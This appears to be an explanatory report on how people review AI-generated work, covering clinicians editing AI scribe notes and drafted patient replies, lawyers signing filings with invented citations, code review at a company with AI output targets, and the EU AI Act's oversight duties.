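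Doctors varied widely in how much they edited, with one changing 1.9% of the scribe's words on average and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this, since ear, nose and throat specialists typically changed about a third of a note and family doctors about 8%. A hospital looking for hasty signers would therefore have to compare doctors with colleagues in the same field. The UC Davis team proposes tracking the share of notes that doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, to catch changes in vigilance early. A sudden rise in unedited notes might also mean that the vendor had improved the scribe.

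When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they correct much more than style. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. In one example, the draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. This is good evidence that some clinicians compare the draft with what they know about the patient. However, the sample contained only edited notes, so it doesn't show how often clinicians sign without looking. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing,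 with the most intensive editing in the assessment and plan, where a mistake is most likely to affect treatment.

Doctors may find it easier to add to a draft than to delete from it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 scribe notes added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. The notes may have contained little invented material, or the doctors may have looked for gaps and paid less attention to the existing text.

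### Errors that remain after signing

Counting the errors that survive review requires comparing signed notes with what happened in the consultation, but most of the scribe studies examine the drafts or the changes doctors made to them. The review article *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% with older speech-recognition software, which turns speech into text without summarising it. So review can remove most errors of some kinds, but a misheard word often looks odd on the page, while a scribe's account of an examination that never took place may read well. The article adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

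Even the number of errors in the drafts is in dispute. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Software proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. The share of notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. In one case, a scribe recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly taken that back.

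UC Davis's 5.3% covers only errors that could cause serious harm, so it is not directly comparable to this audit's 28%. It may also be too low, because the UC Davis doctors rated drafts of their own visits, and any errors they overlooked when reading a draft would be missing from their survey answers.

Notes that clinicians write unaided also contain mistakes, so the fairest comparison would be between signed AI-assisted notes and signed unaided ones. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which AI scribes' notes scored consistently lower than clinicians' notes, particularly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. An AI scribe's note that a doctor has carefully corrected might still be better than one the doctor typed in a hurry.

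### Does careful checking use up the time saved?

Hospitals buy AI drafting tools to save clinicians time. If checking a draft properly takes as long as writing one, clinicians can save time only by checking less carefully.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from a rural hospital system. They trained models on most of the exchanges and tested the models' drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each draft with a clinician's actual reply and counted how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best models would have reduced this editing by only 25% to 26%.

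Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, concludes that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would take to write their own, and describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft replies. But according to the paper, the hospital did not use the models for live messages, and the study estimated the editing rather than timing doctors as they edited the drafts.

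The estimate probably exaggerates how much editing a draft needs. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced the editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI models did. Two competent clinicians write very different replies to the same message, so most of the estimated edits reflect differences in taste and judgement rather than mistakes in the draft. Chen's oncologists did not make most of these changes, and clinicians in Groningen who kept a substantial part of the draft typically changed only 18% of its words.

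Some of the differences between the AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%. The press release describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, and a doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Every statement in the AI's draft could have been true, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements would have let it through.

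Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the paper, thinks that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guesses that doctors will benefit substantially only when they edit less than 30%. Colleagues tell him that drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on short messages.

In live use, time savings have been small or absent. At Groningen, total times were almost identical with and without the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent across pilots and that clinicians almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. At Ohio State University, six primary care clinicians tried drafts from an early model, GPT-3.5, in 2023 and 2024. Two dropped out, and the other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing added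 to their mental workload. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) reports that 44.3% of the 201 drafts later analysed had weaknesses in the information they gave, such as missing the patient's question or being wrong.

These clinicians seem to have taken the review seriously, which is why the tool did not help them. A clinic where drafts saved a lot of time might have a better tool or clinicians who check less, and the time saved is not enough to tell which.

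Scribes raise the same problem. Doctors in the emergency department study produced 248 notes totalling 54,140 words. The researchers estimated that typing them would take 17.4 hours and reading the scribe's drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. But checking a note involves more than reading it once. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing the 248 notes would have taken 18.6 hours, slightly longer than typing them. The two studies used different notes, and typing time leaves out the time spent thinking what to write, so this comparison only illustrates how much the time saved depends on the depth of the review.

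Clinicians' own accounts also differ. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some doctors said the notes needed only minimal editing, while others called extensive editing a burden. Respondents to the survey in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said proofreading sometimes offset the time saved.

### Insurers' doctors and software denials

American health insurers also rely on doctors' signatures, but their doctors sign denials of payment for care. The best-known case involves older software that did not generate text. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company considered appropriate for it. If they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more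 than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests.

Nobody can open a patient's file and read it in 1.2 seconds, so that figure is much stronger evidence of nominal review than an unedited draft reply. The figure is known because the insurer's own system recorded the doctors' time. Denied patients can appeal, which might expose bad decisions, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% to do so.

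Patients sued Cigna in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, including the argument that the patients' insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that a mass sign-off did not provide one. A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the company says the tool does not make them. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers had broken their promises.

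Several states have since passed laws requiring a human to make these decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another licensed professional with relevant expertise to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. AI may assist but may not make that decision. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, is more specific about the doctor's duties. A medical director must review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

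California's law mainly specifies who must make the decision, so a company doctor who approved a list of software denials in bulk might claim to have decided each one. Arizona's requirement of individual review makes that claim harder to defend. It is still hard to tell from a signature whether a doctor used independent judgement, but a regulator could ask for the same kind of time records that revealed the 1.2-second figure.

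## Do sign-off rules hold inside companies and public bodies?

Most companies keep their AI rules and any breaches of them private. Law firms sometimes have to reveal theirs, because a firm that explains a false citation to a judge usually does so in a public court file. At software companies, the systems programmers use to review each other's code record who approved what and when.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's safeguards

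On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed cases and cited one that did not exist, and that Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, told the court about the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later.

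In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described rules that were stricter than most. Its lawyers cannot use generative AI tools until they complete two training modules, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warns that failing to independently check AI output breaks firm policy. The office manual also requires this check. The firm has a separate process for reviewing citations in its legal work, whether or not anyone used AI. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that the citation review had also missed the errors.

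He attached a list of corrections with 42 entries, 21 for the motion and 21 for related filings. The firm does not believe that AI caused the errors in the related filings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* instead puts all 42 in the motion. Some entries correct several mistakes, so there are more than 42 individual errors.

Dietderich does not explain how the firm distinguished AI errors from human ones. The errors it attributes to people include wrong subtitles for two real reports, one from the UN human rights office and one from Amnesty International. A chatbot could easily invent a plausible subtitle, but a person working from memory could make the same mistake.

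| Safeguard | What went wrong | What the firm has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Training before access to AI tools | Unclear | Whether the person who used AI had taken the training, and whether the tool was one of the firm's |
| Duty to check AI output | Someone did not do it | Who it was, and whether lawyers must record their checks |
| Review of all citations | It missed invented and misquoted authorities | Who did it, how many cases they opened, and whether they knew about the AI use |
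| Partner's responsibility for the filing | The motion went to court with the errors | What the partner looked at before it went |

The firm tracks whether lawyers finish their training, but Dietderich mentions no record of whether they check citations. Without such a record, the firm can show that a lawyer knew the rule but not that the lawyer followed it.

The corrections are evidence that the citation review was superficial. Many of them fix page numbers, dates or quotations from real cases. The motion gave the wrong volume, page and year for *Soundview*, a bankruptcy decision. A reviewer who looked up that citation would have landed in the wrong place, so it is hard to believe that anyone checked them all. Either the reviewers checked only a few cases or only the formatting, or nobody did the review. Dietderich's statement that the process "did not identify" the errors is consistent with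 all of these. The lawyers may also have been short of time because it was an emergency motion, but he does not offer that as an excuse.

Legal Cheek reports that Sullivan & Cromwell has not disclosed which lawyers were responsible or whether it disciplined anyone. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* (2026) reports that Dietderich did not name the AI tool.

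Boies Schiller had missed AI errors on its own side only months before it found these. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm's lawyers had apologised in a lawsuit against Amazon for failing to catch AI-invented material from a lawyer at another firm on the same side. Lawyers look for weaknesses in an opponent's brief but may assume that a colleague has already checked the cases in a draft.

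### When a supervisor breaks the rule

Butler Snow, a large American law firm, was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner. The lawyer who used AI was senior to the one who filed the document. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) reports that the firm's June 2023 policy already required written approval and independent verification for generative AI.

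In May 2025 Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two motions and added them to drafts by William Cranford, whom he supervised. Five of the citations were false. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors but not legal accuracy. He told the judge that he did "not typically check citations that are added" by his supervisors. Reeves then approved the first motion, and Cranford signed and filed it.

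Four lawyers' names appeared on that motion. Two of them told the court they had taken no part in drafting or filing it, and neither Reeves nor Cranford had checked the citations. Cranford had put a colleague's name on the second motion by mistake. Reeves also sent edits to the second draft as plain text instead of marked changes, which made it harder to see which citations were new.

Butler Snow (2025) then looked for other breaches, which few organisations do after finding one. Its lawyers checked every citation in 40 federal court cases in which the same team had appeared since April 2023. It also paid an outside firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review with 28 lawyers, who checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither review found another invented case.

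This is good evidence that the team rarely, if ever, filed other invented citations. It is weaker evidence about whether they had been checking, since a citation copied from Westlaw is usually real even if nobody reads the case. The reviews also covered only one team's work in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them.

Judge Anna Manasco removed Reeves, Cranford and their practice group leader from the case but did not sanction the firm. She found that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Butler Snow told her it was putting revised policies in place. Cranford did not know that the citations came from AI, so a revision that only repeated the duty to verify AI output would not have helped him. He needed a rule that whoever files a document checks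 all its citations, including those a supervisor added.

Michael Sanders, a New York lawyer, admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers who use AI must personally review and confirm the results. His appeal brief for a woman who had tripped on a sidewalk cited nonexistent cases and invented quotations from the state's highest court. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that the judges raised the problem themselves at a hearing in May. Sanders later said he could not recall which AI tool he had used. The court ordered him to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500. *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026) gives the date of the order as 23 June.

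The rule Sanders broke relied on the person who used AI to check its output, and Loudon mentions no second reader. The firm's general counsel told the court that any future breach would bring immediate disciplinary action. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that Morgan & Morgan, a larger firm caught citing invented cases, likewise reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could lose their jobs for doing so. Such threats may make lawyers more careful, but they do not help the firm find a skipped check before the court does.

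| Firm | Who used AI | Who could have caught the errors first | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026 | Not disclosed | The firm's citation reviewers | Opposing lawyers |
| Butler Snow, 2025 | A supervising partner | The lawyer who filed the motions | Opposing lawyers |
| Law Offices of Michael S. Lamonsoff, 2026 | The lawyer who filed the brief | Nobody mentioned in the report | The judges |

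The New York court fined a firm that had a policy, and the Alabama court did not. The facts differed, so the cases do not settle how much a written policy protects a firm. A firm's rules may also not reach outside contractors. Wilbur cites a Canadian case, *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which an appeal court held a Calgary lawyer ultimately responsible for invented citations in a document that a contractor had drafted.

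Like the published lists of invented citations, these cases do not show how often the rules fail.

### Code review after a company doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. A colleague can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it before someone merges it into the shared code. The system records each step, so researchers can count reviews without asking people whether they did them.

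*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that each engineer should use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

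The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of the reviewers' work. There were about 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it.

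| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but approvals without comment almost tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

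An approval without comments does not prove that the review was a formality, just as a doctor's unedited reply to a patient does not. It is also unclear how many of the unreviewed changes broke a rule, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Merging those without a human reader followed company policy. The figures are strong evidence that people examined a smaller share of the code, but they do not measure how often people broke the review rules.

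He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers think reviewers were engaging more with AI-written code.

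This is consistent with the fall in commenting. Reviewers may have looked a little harder at AI-written changes than at other changes made that month, but less closely at everything than a year earlier. In addition, the 20% figure measures elapsed time, so a pull request that waits overnight for an overloaded reviewer counts as taking longer even if it gets no more attention. The records do not show how long anyone spent reading.

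### What flat revert rates can show

Reverts, in which a programmer undoes a change after merging it, might become more common if reviewers were letting more bad code through, but He and colleagues found that they fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is poor evidence of quality because it would rise if reviewers approved everything without reading it. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. The flat revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, at least of the kind that breaks a product quickly and visibly.

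But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Undiscovered security holes do not affect the revert rate, nor does code that works today but will be hard to modify later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

Repairs, another sign of quality, look less reassuring. At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, each developer was submitting an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds and 1.4 times as many reverts. As a share of pull requests, bug fixes therefore rose by about 44% and reverts fell by about 22%. The extra fixes may have dealt with old faults that developers now had time to repair, or with new ones in AI-written code.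 The researchers could not tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. In another check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI was creating the faults.

The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use. Reviewers elsewhere may have less code to get through.

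### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to through "pull requests", show a different trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects at first merged more than half of the pull requests from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. Maintainers often receive code from strangers, which may make them warier than employees reading a colleague's work, and they had no executive's output target to meet.

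Projects that skipped some reviews left 69% of AI agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like a sensible way to use limited attention, although a faulty test can hide bugs in the program.

Code that a person writes with AI help may get less scrutiny than code written by an AI agent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open source were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Reviewers who see a person's name may assume that the person has already checked what the AI wrote.

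The speed of a merge is also a poor guide to how carefully people reviewed the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, but that four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on theirs. The faster merges may be because the agents had smaller, better-defined tasks.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight review activities by the time each takes. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower on average for AI-written code. This fits the decline in written comments at He's company, though a ranking cannot show whether reviewers spent less time in total.

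### Shortcuts developers use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers said they set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, occasionally watched it happen, and reviewed the result. Most of them rarely watched, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

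Some reviewed the result thoroughly. One read and approved "every single line", because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. But reviewing was tiring. Developers found code they had not written harder to understand, and whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they had to read everything again in case it had changed other parts. Many took one or more of four shortcuts:

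- They approved the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the person had not known a month earlier.

Of these shortcuts, only tests can compare the code with something outside the AI tool, and only if a person has decided what the tests should check. An agent that misunderstands the task can write faulty code and a test that the faulty code passes. One participant understood this and suggested ignoring the code as long as people took full responsibility for the tests. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

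Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read closely. That is a reasonable explanation, but a company that requires a person to review all AI-written code still couldn't tell from its records whether an approval was based on the code or on the plan. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is, and newer agents have since replaced the ones the developers were using in mid-2025.

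### Public bodies and the EU's AI Act

Public bodies often depend on other organisations' sign-off. Butler Snow filed motions defending a former Alabama prisons commissioner, and the state relied on the firm to check its own work. Manasco wrote that fines have little effect when a client, in this case a state agency, learns of a lawyer's misconduct and keeps him on. An agency could ask for more than the firm's assurance, such as a record of who checked each citation. Public bodies' own rules can fail in much the same way as a law firm's. Judge Wingate's court, for example, issued his order before it had gone through the usual reviews.

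Unlike an internal policy, the EU's AI Act makes some human oversight a legal duty for both companies and public authorities. The duty covers only what the Act calls high-risk systems, including AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 binds providers, the organisations that develop such a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

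Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep any logs it controls that the system generates automatically for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum reading time or an acceptable rate of missed errors, and neither generally requires a signature on each decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise such frameworks for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. A benefits office could appoint a trained official with full authority to overrule the system, then assign them 300 cases a day. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that met the duty to provide support.

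Most of the work described above falls outside both articles. A tool that helps a law firm draft a client's motion is not normally a high-risk system, nor is an assistant that writes code for a customer-support platform. Article 14 is about people overseeing the finished system while it is in use, and does not by itself require anyone to read the AI-written code inside it. Dhanorkar and colleagues read the Act more broadly, and suggest that it legally requires developers to oversee agents, especially on high-risk systems.

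EU legislators have postponed both articles. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

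## Why does a required review turn into a signature without a check?

Lawyers, editors and doctors have approved AI output without properly checking it, often when their organisation's rules required them to check. In his 2022 survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, Green argues that such rules can do harm even when everyone follows them.

### Green's argument

Green sorts the policies into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

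Green thinks none of the three approaches protects people reliably. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. No policy defines meaningful involvement. One common suggestion is to explain the algorithm's reasoning to the official, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one evaluation Green cites, however, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

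Green's second objection is that a review requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it needs to be accurate, which a judge's discretion can't ensure.

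The requirement also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. By the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

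All of Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and some comes from 1990s research on cockpit automation. None of it covers people reviewing chatbot-written text. His points about legitimacy and blame depend less on the type of tool. A law firm can also reassure clients by pointing to its review rule, then blame one lawyer when the review fails.

Green proposes replacing individual oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. Green would presume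 that oversight does not work until the agency shows otherwise. A hospital following this approach would test its own doctors on faulty drafts, as Biro's study did, before buying a tool that relies on their review.

### Professionals who could overrule the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task.

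One group chose without help, another had recommendations from a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored them. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The warning and the power to overrule the AI did not prevent this.

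But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The AI used small statistical models trained on data from 528 people, and nobody lost a real job or loan, so the study is weak evidence of how often a manager would approve a chatbot's report without reading it.

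Other recent work also suggests that people do not always accept what a machine tells them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with members of the public in an identification task, and reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers paid by the task, with no stake in the result. Three studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others with experts found none.

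This criticism of the laboratory evidence is reasonable, but it does not show that professionals review well. The primary care doctors in Biro's study were experts doing a familiar task, and they still missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A reviewer who rejects good advice may not have checked it either. The contrast between experts and workers paid by the task also suggests that review conditions matter, and employers control most of those conditions.

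### Five organisational causes

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organisations as one of three sources of automation bias, alongside users and technical design. The evidence on organisations is mostly indirect.

**Reviewers often lack time to check.** *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people searching images of luggage were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Missed targets accounted for most of the difference, though false alarms also rose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took more work.

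An organisation could estimate how much review time a tool will need before buying it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by staff at Scale AI, which sells AI services to companies, proposes a method for this. The researchers gave AI agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. They then calculated how many answers a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to be right at least 76% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. For 1,000 cases at 15 minutes each (an invented figure), that is 98 hours of review against 74. A hospital that compared only the accuracy scores would miss that GPT-5.4 needed a third more of its clinicians' time.

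**Output grows faster than the number of reviewers.** At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore had about half as much time for each change, unless they gave up other work.

**The reviewer cannot see the sources.** Someone who has only the draft can judge whether it sounds right but not whether a quotation matches the recording. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 also caught fewer false citations when it had no access to databases.

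People who have access to the sources still don't always check them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA in the late 1990s, describes students who flew simulated flights with a computer that told them when to act. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that the instruments on the same screen were always right. The computer gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. It also failed to mention six events, of which these students missed an average of 2.44, while students without the computer missed only 0.18. The computer still improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, so an organisation might reasonably keep such a tool despite the new errors.

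**Each signer relies on the others.** *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes the diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share and unconsciously leave it to others. This also happens when they share the task with a machine. Skitka's students who felt that the computer relieved them of responsibility made more errors. In her second experiment, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair was told to help monitor the instruments but also had arithmetic problems to solve, much like a busy colleague acting as second reader. Butler Snow's motion fits the same pattern, since it had four lawyers' names on it and its new citations were unchecked.

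**The reviewer is responsible but may not feel able to refuse.** Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A reviewer like this may check the output, find a problem and sign anyway.

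*Don't blame me* (2026) sets out two conditions for holding an overseer morally responsible. The overseer must be able to understand what went wrong and how to prevent it, and must have caused or contributed to the harm. The paper describes a dilemma in which restricting what the overseer can do may make a system safer but weakens the case for holding that person responsible.

The EU's AI Act addresses only part of this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that deployers control the organisational and motivational causes of automation bias, but the Act explicitly places the duty to make overseers aware of the bias on providers. That duty therefore does not cover an employer who sets an official's daily quota of cases.

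### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer with enough time and the right documents may look less carefully when there is seldom anything to find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 *Nature* paper by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, demonstrated this with volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

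Professionals show the same effect as volunteers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When the same radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. People who seldom find a target need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

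If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, better AI would change what their review achieves. The table applies the *Nature* paper's miss rates, including 16% when one image in ten contains a target, to 1,000 documents with at most one error each.

| Documents with an error | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
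| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Readers are still better off in the last row, because only three errors reach them. But the reviewer reads 1,000 documents to catch seven errors, and will probably notice how rarely they find one. An employer might reasonably cut review time at that point, even if the three remaining errors were serious.

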